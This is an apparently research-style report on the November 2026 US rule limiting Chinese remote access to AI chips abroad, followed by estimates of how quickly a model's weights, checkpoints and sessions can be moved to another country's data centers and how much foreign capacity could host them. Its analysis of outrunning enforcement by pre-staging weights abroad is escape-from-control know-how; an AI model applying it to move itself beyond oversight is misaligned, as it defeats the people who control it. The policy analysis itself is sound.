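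The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in January 2009 that its export rules did not cover supplying computing power through the cloud, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). But since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies, including their operations in other countries. BIS (2026) reminded exporters of this requirement in May 2026.

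The Chinese business magazine Caijing described the resulting practice in *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* ("Risks are rising for Chinese companies using Southeast Asian computing power"). Many companies trained their models abroad, where they could rent the best chips, and ran inference at home, where weaker chips were sufficient. Renting could still be illegal if the customer was on a US blacklist or hid its identity behind a shell company. Contracted capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, grew from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts.

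By 2026 Chinese companies were probably getting more computing power from renting than they had from two years of smuggling. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts China's remote access to foreign clouds at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. It gives a forecast, made before the rules changed, of 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

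The United States began to control remote use of AI chips on 19 November 2026. That was four years, one month and 12 days after it first controlled their export.

Preparing the new rule took very little of this time. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of breaking export controls to build its Kimi K3 model. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Kratsios said Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used others in Thailand. Stan (2026) reports in *White House* that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed.

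Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that by 7 August BIS was mapping how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas. The rule took effect 120 days after Kratsios's accusation. Congress had started earlier but moved more slowly. In January the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill to treat remote access as an export, but the bill was still waiting in the Senate in August, and BIS acted without it.

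Most of the four years passed before the US government decided that renting was a problem it should solve, much as the G20 had been slow to threaten the tax havens. Chinese developers used that time to train models, which they keep whatever happens to the data centers.

### How the remote-access rule works

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data center will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data center that starts serving such customers after buying its chips also needs a licence.

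BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800, and the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

A data center in Johor that rented 1,000 H100s to Chinese companies would need a licence, because the chips score 15.8 million in total. If it rented out only 700, they would score about 11.1 million and it wouldn't need one. The owner couldn't avoid the licence by putting 500 chips in each of two connected buildings, because the threshold also applies to "linked data centers" that share work as a single system.

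The economist Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, argues that a threshold this low covers almost any AI data center. It also makes it impractical to evade the controls at scale by splitting work across many sites. To get 1 million H100-equivalents without licences, Chinese companies would need more than 1,300 unconnected sites. That might work for inference, where each request can go to a different site, but large training runs need many chips working closely together.

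American officials can stop a data center in Johor from getting more American chips, though they cannot switch it off. Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". FATCA put similar pressure on foreign banks. The threat should work best on operators that want to keep buying new chips. Operators content with their existing machines have less to lose, at least until those machines are out of date.

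BIS also tried to make other countries less attractive as places to evade the controls. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American companies are exempt from this requirement if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). BIS has also threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

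The remote-access requirement has a large exception for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops and social networks use. A customer could claim to be running one while training something else, and the data center's operator would have to detect this. The rule requires operators to investigate who owns and controls their customers. Banks have had trouble doing the same with shell companies.

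### The first weeks

Chinese companies expected the rule. *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites a 12 November Reuters report that some had contacted data centers abroad about reserving capacity and that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed doing so. Nvidia had already begun restricting its partners. It set them a 51% quota for non-Chinese business, according to Downing's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026), while the black-market price of a rack of its B300 chips rose to $2.8 million.

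*B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Asian data centers started looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones after the rule took effect. The rental price of a B300 fell about 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. This fits a loss of Chinese demand, though a small fall over a few weeks could have other causes.

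On 24 November Malaysia advised data centers not to host or serve seven companies on US blacklists, including Megaspeed, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). The advice did not cover other Chinese customers. Still, it suggests that Malaysia, one of the most important host countries, does not want to become a haven if that means losing American chips.

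Moonshot expects the loss of overseas computing to slow it down considerably. It usually has a major release about every six months, but that gap could stretch to a year or longer if it lost its overseas access completely, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had hoped to release its next flagship model by the end of 2026, but the new restrictions could delay it until early 2027 or later.

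Unnamed people made these forecasts a week after the rule took effect. The Moonshot forecast also assumes a complete loss of access, which licences and small rentals might prevent. At the same time, American AI companies were making it harder to train other models on their models' answers, a technique called distillation. That had already contributed to Z.AI's delay, so if Chinese releases do slow down, it will be difficult to tell how much the chip rule contributed.

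If the forecast is roughly right, the rule would slow Moonshot but not stop it. Moonshot is based in Beijing and can keep its model weights there, where American officials cannot seize them. It can also copy the weights to another country at any time. But to train its next model on schedule, it would need thousands of advanced chips from an owner willing to risk its own future supply.

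## How quickly can an AI model move between data centers?

A company that copies its model's weights abroad doesn't yet have a working service there. Suppose the model is already answering customers and the company wants to move it. The company has to:

1. get an account at the new data center and start the machines;
2. send the weights;
3. load the weights into the accelerators' memory and start the model;
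4. restore working data, such as conversations in progress;
5. redirect users to the new site.

The original can keep running during the first three steps, so customers may notice nothing until the fourth. The first step depends mostly on whether suitable accelerators are available. We assume for now that they are, and that the company already has an account.

### Sending the weights

Network speeds are in bits per second and file sizes are in bytes, which have eight bits each. So:

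transfer time = 8 × file size in bytes ÷ bandwidth in bits per second

Take a model with a trillion parameters (the learned numbers that make up the weights) and one byte for each. The file is 1 terabyte (TB), or 8 trillion bits. A link of 1 gigabit per second (Gbps) carries a billion bits a second, so it needs 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. Faster links cut the time in proportion:

| File | 1 Gbps | 10 Gbps | 100 Gbps |
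|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| Training checkpoint, 16 TB | 36 hours | 3.6 hours | 21 minutes |

The middle column is probably the most realistic for an ordinary customer. *Green Distributed AI Training* (Tomei, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) models the movement of AI jobs between sites and assumes a speed of 10 Gbps, based on the links between Amazon's cloud regions.

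The company would need the checkpoint in the second row to resume training the same model elsewhere. Yao and He (2026), in *FlashNext-RL*, count 16 bytes per parameter for a common training method. Four hold a precise copy of the parameter, four hold its gradient (the latest estimate of how to adjust it), and eight hold two running averages. Sixteen bytes is somewhat high for a checkpoint, because the company could save 4 TB by leaving out the gradients and recomputing them. Yao and He used a leaner training method and stored each weight in two bytes, and the checkpoint they saved was 923 gigabytes (GB), about four times the size of the weights.

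Other models need less than one byte per parameter. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion parameters, takes up 805 GB, according to *FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It would cross a 10 Gbps link in about 11 minutes.

The formula gives the shortest possible time, and real transfers are slower. *TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, in which a 9-billion-parameter model was sent between two data centers. The weights came to 20 GB and each machine had a 200 Gbps connection, so the transfer would have taken 0.8 seconds at full speed. It took 2.5 seconds, so the link ran at about a third of its nominal speed. At that rate, the 1 TB model would take about two minutes.

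This comes closest to measuring the second step on its own, but it was an easy case. The receiving machines were already running an earlier version of the model, so they didn't have to start it. Ye and colleagues don't give the distance between the data centers, and few customers can get 200 Gbps to another country.

The same test shows why a company with many copies of a model doesn't have to send the weights between data centers many times. Four copies at the second data center needed new weights. With the older software, each copy fetched them over the long link, and all four waited 7.8 seconds. With TensorHub, only the first copy used the long link. The others got the weights from machines in the same building in 0.45 seconds.

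If a company with a hundred thousand copies of a model sent 1 TB separately for each copy over a 100 Gbps link, the transfer would take 8 million seconds, or about three months. Sending the model once takes 80 seconds, and the new site can then make the other copies itself.

### Inside a cluster

Engineers have reported much faster transfers of much larger models, but only between machines that are close together. Licker, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *fabric-lib*, describe a system at the AI search company Perplexity that updates trillion-parameter models in 1.3 seconds. In one test it sent the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2 from 256 GPUs used for training to 128 used for inference. (Moonshot's own software takes about 20 seconds to update the model across thousands of GPUs, according to *SparseRL-Sync* (2026).)

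Every GPU in the Perplexity test had its own 400 Gbps connection, so the 128 receiving GPUs could together take in 51,200 Gbps, about 500 times the capacity of a 100 Gbps link between countries. The GPUs could also write directly into one another's memory, which Ye and colleagues' machines could not do between data centers.

FlashBoot copies a model's weights even faster, but over an even shorter distance. Zhu and colleagues tested it on an Nvidia GB300 NVL72, a rack that joins 72 GPUs with very fast internal connections. Once DeepSeek-V4-Pro was running on one machine in the rack, FlashBoot copied the model's weights to eight others in about 0.32 seconds. Loading the weights from a machine's own main memory took 2.1 seconds. Two existing loading programs took between 45 and 117 seconds, depending on whether the model file was in memory or on disk.

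The 2.1-second figure excludes reading the file from disk, which takes about a minute. FlashBoot reads the file in the background while the rest of the software starts. The 0.32-second copy relies on one GPU reading another's memory through the rack's internal connections. The software can't yet do that over the ordinary network between racks.

So neither system shows that a trillion-parameter model can cross a border in a second or two. They are useful after the first copy has arrived, when the company wants to load the model onto the rest of the new site's machines.

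Even within a cluster, sending the data can be a small part of moving a model. Yao and He's network could deliver a full set of weights to a machine in about 0.7 seconds, but an update took 15 to 18 seconds. Most of that time was spent collecting the pieces of the model from the training GPUs, converting them to another format and loading them at the other end.

### Starting the model

Once the weights are on a disk at the new site, the company still has to start the model. Yuan, He and colleagues (2026), in *InstantInfer*, measured how long this takes with widely used software:

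| Parameters | Approximate start-up time |
|---|---|
| Under 10 billion | 50 seconds |
| About 70 billion | 160 seconds |
| Over 400 billion | 300 seconds |

They also timed the stages for a model with 30 billion parameters. Launching the software and connecting the GPUs took 26 seconds. Moving the weights from disk to the GPUs took 58 seconds, and final preparations, such as reserving memory for conversations and compiling code, took another 23 seconds. InstantInfer makes start-up up to seven times faster, mainly by running steps at the same time and reading the weights in larger blocks.

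Some of the delay is hard to remove. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026) describes a system that keeps part of the software ready in advance. It cut the start-up time of a 7-billion-parameter model by 78%, to 16 seconds. Getting the server ready, routing the request and producing the first piece of the answer took the last 3.6 of those seconds.

A company can avoid the transfer by storing a copy of the weights at the new site in advance. *Gleam* (2026) measured the benefit for a small model on a 1 Gbps local network. Loading the weights took about 150 seconds over the network, compared with 9 seconds when the receiving machine had already stored them.

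For the trillion-parameter model, assume that start-up takes five minutes, as it did for Yuan and colleagues' largest models. The second and third steps together then take:

| Situation | Sending | Starting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy already stored at the new site | None | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 100 Gbps link | 80 seconds | 5 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 10 Gbps link | 13 minutes | 5 minutes | 18 minutes |
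| 1 Gbps link | 2.2 hours | 5 minutes | 2.3 hours |

Having a copy of the weights already stored at the destination saves the company about a minute if the link is fast and more than two hours if it is slow. It also protects the company against losing the link, since officials can't stop the transfer by cutting the connection after the weights have arrived. The company could store the weights long before it has any dispute with its government, and they would fit on a single large disk drive.

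A stored copy goes out of date when the company improves its model, but updating the copy can require sending little data. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) found that fewer than 2% of a model's weights changed in each update during reinforcement learning, a type of training in which the model attempts tasks and the trainer adjusts it according to the results. The sender can transmit only the changed weights, using six bytes for each, four for its position and two for its new value.

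A model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each is a 16 GB file, which takes just over two minutes to send at 1 Gbps. If 2% of the weights change (160 million values), the update is a little under 1 GB and takes less than eight seconds. Sending only the changes works just for a series of small updates, so the company would have to send an entirely new model in full.

Some companies already update distant sites by sending only the changes to a model's weights. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has inference clusters in several places that rebuild the latest weights from a chain of changes kept in ordinary cloud storage, according to *SparseRL-Sync*. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a training system that sends such changes over the public internet to machines around the world. A government looking for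 suspicious transfers of weights would therefore have to distinguish them from many routine ones.

### Moving conversations and users

While a model answers a user, it keeps intermediate results, called the *KV cache*, in the accelerators' memory so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every word. A company moving the service can send the cache, or send only the text and let the model at the new site reprocess it.

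Tomei and colleagues put the text at 10 to 100 kilobytes and the cache at 1 to 10 GB. For one conversation, it hardly matters which is sent. Sending a 10 GB cache takes eight seconds at 10 Gbps, and processing the text again can take about as long. In one of Licker and colleagues' tests, a model with 235 billion parameters needed 17 seconds to read a prompt of 128,000 tokens (roughly, pieces of words).

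A busy service could move much faster by sending its users' text instead of their caches. If 10,000 users each had a 10 GB cache, sending all the caches at 10 Gbps would take 22 hours. Their text would total at most 1 GB and take less than a second to send. The company would presumably send the text and accept a slow first answer after the move.

The new site cannot take over completely until it also has the customer records and the files that AI agents are working on, which could be much larger than the weights. As with the weights, a company can avoid a long last-minute transfer by keeping up-to-date copies at both sites.

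Redirecting users is the easiest step to do gradually. The company can send new requests to the new site as soon as the model is ready there, while the old site finishes the requests it has already accepted. If officials shut down the old site first, the company loses any conversations it hasn't saved elsewhere, but it can still serve new ones.

### When is a link too slow?

Whether 18 minutes or 36 hours is too long depends on the deadline. Tomei and colleagues offer a way to think about this, although they had a different purpose. They wanted to move training jobs between small data centers at wind and solar farms, to use electricity that the grid couldn't take. Such a surplus might last two and a half hours. In their model, a move is worthwhile only if:

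transfer time + loading time + pause < 10% of the time the surplus will last

Ten percent of two and a half hours is 15 minutes. Tomei and colleagues assume about ten seconds for loading and 0.4 seconds for the pause, which leaves nearly all of the 15 minutes for the transfer. At 10 Gbps, a 40 GB checkpoint takes about half a minute, well within the limit. A 16 TB checkpoint takes 3.6 hours at the same speed, so it exceeds the limit and would arrive after the surplus had ended.

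Their published results are stricter than this formula. They treat checkpoints above 100 GB as impractical to move, and their simulation rejected a 280 GB checkpoint on a 10 Gbps link. But moving 280 GB at that speed takes less than four minutes, well under the 15-minute limit, so the formula is a better guide than their size categories.

A company trying to escape a law has a different deadline. It doesn't need the move to take only a tenth of the time available, as long as it finishes before officials act:

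transfer time + loading time + pause < time until enforcement

Suppose an order takes effect in 24 hours and the company starts copying files at once. It can send the 1 TB of weights in time over any of the three links. It can send the 16 TB checkpoint at 10 Gbps with 20 hours to spare, but at 1 Gbps the transfer would miss the deadline by about 12 hours. If officials act without notice, only the files that have already arrived are safe.

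A slow link therefore gives governments little protection. A link far too slow for moving workloads to wherever there is surplus wind power can still transfer a model's weights before a legal process that takes weeks is finished. To stop the weights from leaving, officials would have to act before the company expected it or restrict transfers in advance.

### Why training is harder to move

Inference is easy to divide among data centers because each copy of a model answers its own users and doesn't need to communicate with the others. A company can move one copy to Norway and another to Brazil, or move a tenth of its copies today and the rest next week. If one site fails, the others can continue.

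In a large training run, thousands of accelerators work on one model. Each might hold only some of the model's layers, or a slice of each layer, and they constantly exchange results. If a company moved a few of them abroad, the others would have to wait for data sent over a much slower link.

The new cluster may also have a different number of accelerators, in which case the company has to divide the model again. *Direct Model State Migration for Elastic Training of Large Language Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model with 16 layers spread over four devices, four on each. If only two devices are available after the move, each has to hold eight layers and the associated training state, such as running averages.

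Liu and colleagues report that even good checkpoint-based methods often take tens to hundreds of seconds to move a multi-GPU training run to different devices within a shared cluster. Their own system is two to six times faster because it sends the missing pieces directly from one device to another. That requires fast connections between the old and new devices, which a company moving abroad wouldn't have. Tomei and colleagues modeled only jobs that fit on a single GPU, which excludes these training runs.

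Finding a second cluster with thousands of closely connected, idle accelerators is probably harder than accommodating the transfer time. Training can last for months, so a 3.6-hour pause to send a checkpoint over a 10 Gbps link would be a minor setback.

Reinforcement learning makes the difference between inference and training less clear, because the model's attempts at tasks during training are inference. Ye and colleagues report that producing these attempts can take more than 90% of the time. Yao and He used one of their four machines to adjust the weights and the other three to produce the attempts and run supporting software.

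The machines that produce the attempts can be far apart. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model with the help of volunteers' machines around the world. It worked like this:

1. A central group of machines updated the weights and sent them to relay servers.
2. The volunteers' machines downloaded the weights in pieces, starting before the relay servers had the whole file.
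3. They used the model to attempt mathematics and programming problems.
4. Other machines checked that the volunteers had run the right model and not tampered with the results.
5. The central machines used the valid attempts to update the weights again.

Volunteers could join or leave without interrupting the training, but the fifth step stayed on the central machines. If officials had seized those machines, training would have stopped until the developers set up replacements and resumed from a saved checkpoint.

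The model had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the trillion-parameter models that companies now train. Still, the method could be useful to a developer that has one good cluster and can rent only small amounts of computing power elsewhere. Under the American remote-access rule of November 2026, for example, a Chinese developer might try to spread the inference part of its training over many sites below the threshold. The rule's provision on linked data centers might cover this, but officials would first have to discover that the sites were connected.

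Researchers are also trying to reduce the communication needed for the rest of training. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* tested a method in which groups of machines train separately for a while, then exchange only the most important changes to the model. Each group sent about 4% to 5% of the values it would otherwise have sent. If this works for the largest models, training runs could eventually be easier to spread between countries, though each group would still need enough accelerators to train the model on its own.

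### What can move in minutes

A prepared company can probably start an existing model at a second data center in minutes if it has a link of about 10 Gbps or a stored copy of the weights, and the accelerators are ready. None of the experiments followed a very large model through all five steps between two countries, so the 18-minute estimate combines a calculated transfer time with start-up times from a different test. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, but even an hour would be much faster than most governments can respond.

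After that hour, the company would have a working model abroad, but not necessarily enough capacity to replace its old service. Each additional copy can use the same file but needs its own accelerators. If the company ran 100,000 copies at home and the new site can run only 1,000, it has moved 1% of its capacity, and a faster link won't help it move the rest.

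## What must be waiting at the destination, and how long does it take to build?

A company that has sent its model abroad can run only as many copies as the accelerators there can hold. Each copy normally needs at least enough accelerator memory for the model's weights and the KV caches of the conversations in progress.

The trillion-parameter model discussed earlier has 1 TB of weights. An Nvidia H100 has 80 GB of memory, and the later H200 has 141 GB. A standard server holds eight of either.

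| Hardware | Total memory | Left after loading 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| One server with eight H100s | 640 GB | Model doesn't fit |
| One server with eight H200s | 1,128 GB | 128 GB |
| Two servers with eight H100s each | 1,280 GB | 280 GB |

At 1 to 10 GB per conversation, the H200 server has room for 12 to 128 conversations at a time, and the pair of H100 servers has room for 28 to 280. The real numbers would be lower because the software also takes up memory.

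So one copy needs 8 H200s or 16 H100s, and a hundred thousand copies need 800,000 H200s or 1.6 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, across research, training and inference. A company running a hundred thousand copies of a model this size would be one of the largest AI developers in the world.

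The H100-equivalent is an awkward unit for counting copies because it ignores memory. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so it counts as one H100-equivalent, but it has almost twice as much memory. An estimate of how many copies fit on a given number of H100-equivalents can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

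### What 50,000 free chips would do

Suppose a population of copies uses 1 million H100-equivalents at home, and only 50,000 are free abroad. (Both numbers are invented.) Then:

share that can resume at once = free capacity ÷ capacity needed = 50,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 5%

The other 95% has to wait for more chips.

The need for hardware holds back a big business much more than a small, dangerous operation. Losing 95% of its capacity would be a disaster for a company with millions of paying customers. But 50,000 chips can still run 3,125 to 6,250 copies of the trillion-parameter model, depending on how much memory each chip has, and each copy can work on many tasks at once. That may be plenty for someone who wants to run a fraud or break into computer networks.

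The company could also get more use out of the 50,000 chips. If half of its million H100-equivalents did research and training, it could pause that work and use the 50,000 chips to cover 10% of its inference. It could let customers wait longer for answers, drop unprofitable customers or give everybody a smaller model. These measures would help it survive for a while, but it still couldn't provide most of its old service.

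### Who owns the chips, and where are they?

Figures on who owns the world's AI chips say little about where the chips are or who uses them.

Ownership is becoming more concentrated. The five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 63% in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The Chinese companies own 5%, about half as much as Meta alone.

The best-known AI developers own very little of the computing power they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI attributes the rented chips to these providers. If either developer wanted to leave the United States, it would have to leave most of its computing power behind or persuade its providers to move too.

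Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records, of where AI computing power is located. It estimates that since 2022, 72% has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. China's share is higher here than in the ownership figures, but the two estimates use different methods and cover different periods, so the shares can't be compared directly.

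Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If 18% of them went to countries other than the United States and China, those countries had about 3.6 million. The invented population would need more than a quarter of those chips, and nearly all of the 3.6 million already had users.

Few sites outside the United States could take a large share of such a population. Epoch AI tracks big AI data centers with satellite images and permits, and the sites below are among the largest it has found abroad, except for Colossus 2 in Memphis, which is included for comparison. Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI. The forecasts date from June 2026, except for Horinger's.

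| Site | Chip owner | H100-equivalents running | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, United States | SpaceX | 1,475,000 | |
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | Not identified | 280,000 | 490,000 by October 2026 |
| Zhangbei, China | Alibaba | 130,000 | |
| Batam, Indonesia | Oracle | 84,000 | |
| Horinger, China | Huawei | 81,000 | 141,000 in early 2028 |
| Sines, Portugal | Nscale | 32,000 | 470,000 by September 2027 |
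| Stargate UAE | G42 | None yet in November 2025 | 250,000 by December 2026 and 2 million by January 2028 |

The five foreign sites already running had about 607,000 H100-equivalents in total, or 41% of what Colossus 2 has. Epoch AI last observed most of them in the first half of 2026, so some have probably grown since. Its database, which began with American sites, covered only an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power in September 2026, according to *AI data centers*. There may well be more capacity abroad than the table shows, but probably at smaller sites.

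The table also shows that a site's location reveals little about who controls its chips. The Batam site is in Indonesia, but the American company Oracle owns the chips. In Portugal, Nscale, a British company, owns chips that Microsoft uses.

A haven that couldn't buy American chips would need much more electricity to do the same work. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Huawei site's computing equipment needs 170 megawatts (MW) for its 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2,100 watts each. Colossus 2 needs 1,246 MW for 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, or about 845 watts each. So the Huawei site uses roughly two and a half times as much power per unit of computing.

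### Could a company rent 50,000 chips in a hurry?

In early 2026 it would have had almost no chance. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps customers find chips to rent, reported that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU. When the firm looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half of the providers it asked had none. Sixty-four H100s would run four copies of the trillion-parameter model. Customers had also booked all the new capacity due to open before August or September.

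Prices rose too, from $1.70 an hour for an H100 on a one-year contract in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. But price is a poor guide to whether chips are available today, because providers of on-demand chips usually set a fixed price and rarely change it. In a shortage, they run out of chips before they raise prices. Longer contracts make up most of the rental market by value, and the AI developers' largest deals run for four or five years, so a company that has to leave this week is looking in the smallest part of the market.

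By late 2026 more servers were available to rent, but reports conflicted on whether the shortage was over. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply". Brokers told The Information that some AI startups had committed to more servers than they needed, and its article *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that developers were renting out the surplus. But according to InternetUA's *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (2026), prices in early December showed little sign of falling demand.

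Most of this disagreement comes from the choice of starting date. The price-index company Ornn put the rent of an Nvidia B200, a newer chip than the H200, at $6.38 an hour in early September and $8.92 in early December. A report by the Chinese news service Cailianshe, reposted by SpaceX资讯 (2026) as *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35%*, gives a price of $9.07 in late November, 8.8% below the peak on 8 November. That implies a peak of about $9.95. So rents rose by more than half in two months, then fell by a little over a quarter of that increase by early December.

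Other chips had fallen further from their peaks, the H200 by 16% to $6.53 and the B300 by 24% to $10.87. Price levels differ between indexes, though. SemiAnalysis had the B200 at $6.62 in early December, about a quarter below Ornn's figure. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares the older H100's October transaction price of $2.74 with a median advertised price of $3.53 that month.

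*Sing Tao Daily*'s *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026) reported in November that H100 rents had risen nearly 60% in a year. Such a rise for a chip several generations old suggests that few suitable chips were idle, although some analysts attributed part of it to tight credit.

A cluster close to the size in the example came on the market in November. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s from SpaceX, and SpaceX began looking for another tenant at about $5 an hour per chip. The whole cluster would cost about $250,000 an hour, or $2.2 billion a year. SpaceX was offering it for early 2027, so a new tenant couldn't have moved in immediately. Renting it also wouldn't help a company trying to escape American law.

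The American remote-access rule may have freed far more. The chief executive of General Compute, which rents out AI chips, guessed that perhaps 1 gigawatt (GW) of computing would return to the market as providers cut ties with Chinese customers. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents and 1.9 GW of data center capacity. At the same ratio, 1 GW would be about 900,000 H100-equivalents, nearly enough for the whole invented population.

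This is one executive's guess, and the chips would reach the market in many separate lots. General Compute's chief executive didn't expect an extraordinary glut. Still, spare capacity can grow quickly when a government forces one group of customers out, and another group can then use it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects American developers to be among those who benefit.

### Paying someone else to move out

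A rich company can pay others to give up chips they are already using, so it doesn't have to find idle ones. It would have many chip users to choose from. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran things like recommendation systems, image generators and smaller companies' models.

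In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, SpaceX's older Memphis data center, which has around 300,000 H100-equivalents. It also rented part of Colossus 2. The first agreement covered about 325,000 GPUs for $1.25 billion a month, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026). That is roughly $5.30 per GPU per hour, more than twice what an H100 cost on a one-year contract in March, though some of Anthropic's chips were newer. Later contracts raised the planned spending to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029. SpaceX expected to deliver the last of the capacity in December, seven months after the first deal.

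An operating data center with a willing owner can therefore provide capacity much sooner than a construction site. In the example, a site like Colossus 1 would let another 30% of the population resume. Such a site would be hard to find in a haven. Only one foreign site in the table was anywhere near that size, and it was in Malaysia, which depends on American chips.

The machines also have to suit the work. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into network delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers. It couldn't make the site work for its own Grok models and rented it out instead. Those problems matter much less for inference, so a company can move inference to hardware that would be unsuitable for a training run.

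Less capacity is free than average power use suggests. Epoch AI reports that AI data centers typically draw 60% to 80% of their maximum power, partly because of idle time and maintenance. But a chip that is idle for a few minutes between jobs is still reserved for a customer. Its owner could sell that time to a newcomer only for work that can be interrupted at short notice.

### How long it takes to build a large site

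If the company can't rent enough chips, somebody has to build a data center for it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that large American sites took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW, enough to supply around a million American homes. It dated three milestones for each site:

1. Construction begins when satellite images or local permits show land clearing or building work.
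2. The site starts operating when documents or images indicate a finished building with cooling and power. Without better evidence, Epoch AI assumes this happens 150 days after the roof is complete.
3. The site reaches 1 GW when its total power capacity, including cooling, passes that level.

Researchers can estimate a data center's power from satellite images because the chips give off so much heat. They measure the chillers and cooling towers, then calculate how much equipment these could keep cool. Epoch AI warns that the true cooling capacity could be half or twice the estimate. In the two cases where it knew the real figure, the estimates were almost exact, and in others they were within a factor of 1.5 of what the number of chips implied.

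The cooling equipment also makes a large data center very hard to hide. A government worried about a haven would probably see the site months before the first chips were running.

The one-year figure at the bottom of the range was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2, which the company seems to have missed. In April 2026, about 13 months after construction began, Epoch AI counted 560,000 H100-equivalents there. At the site's later ratio of power to computing, those chips would draw about 470 MW, or perhaps 600 MW with cooling. Even so, Colossus 2 grew from nothing in February 2025 to 1,475,000 H100-equivalents by November 2026. An equally fast builder could house the whole invented population in less than two years.

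A company can also start using a site before it is complete. Colossus 2 had its first 280,000 H100-equivalents by October 2025, less than eight months after construction began. Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio went from none in late September 2025 to about 410,000 four months later, though construction there began before September. The best-known quick build is Colossus 1, which xAI says it converted from an empty factory in Memphis into a data center with 100,000 GPUs in 122 days in 2024.

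These were exceptional, well-funded projects. Epoch AI put the typical cost in late 2025 at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. At Colossus 2's efficiency, the 950,000 H100-equivalents missing in the example would need about 0.8 GW and cost around $35 billion.

The time needed to build the missing 95% depends on the builder. DayOne's Nusajaya site in Johor grew from 34,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 280,000 in January 2026.

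| Pace of building | H100-equivalents added per month | Time to add 950,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nusajaya, December 2024 to January 2026 | 19,000 | About 4 years |
| Colossus 2, February 2025 to November 2026 | 70,000 | About 14 months |

The table assumes steady growth, but real sites grow in jumps as each building opens. A country could also build several sites at once. With four growing as fast as Nusajaya, it could add the 950,000 in about a year if it could get the chips.

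### Waiting for electricity

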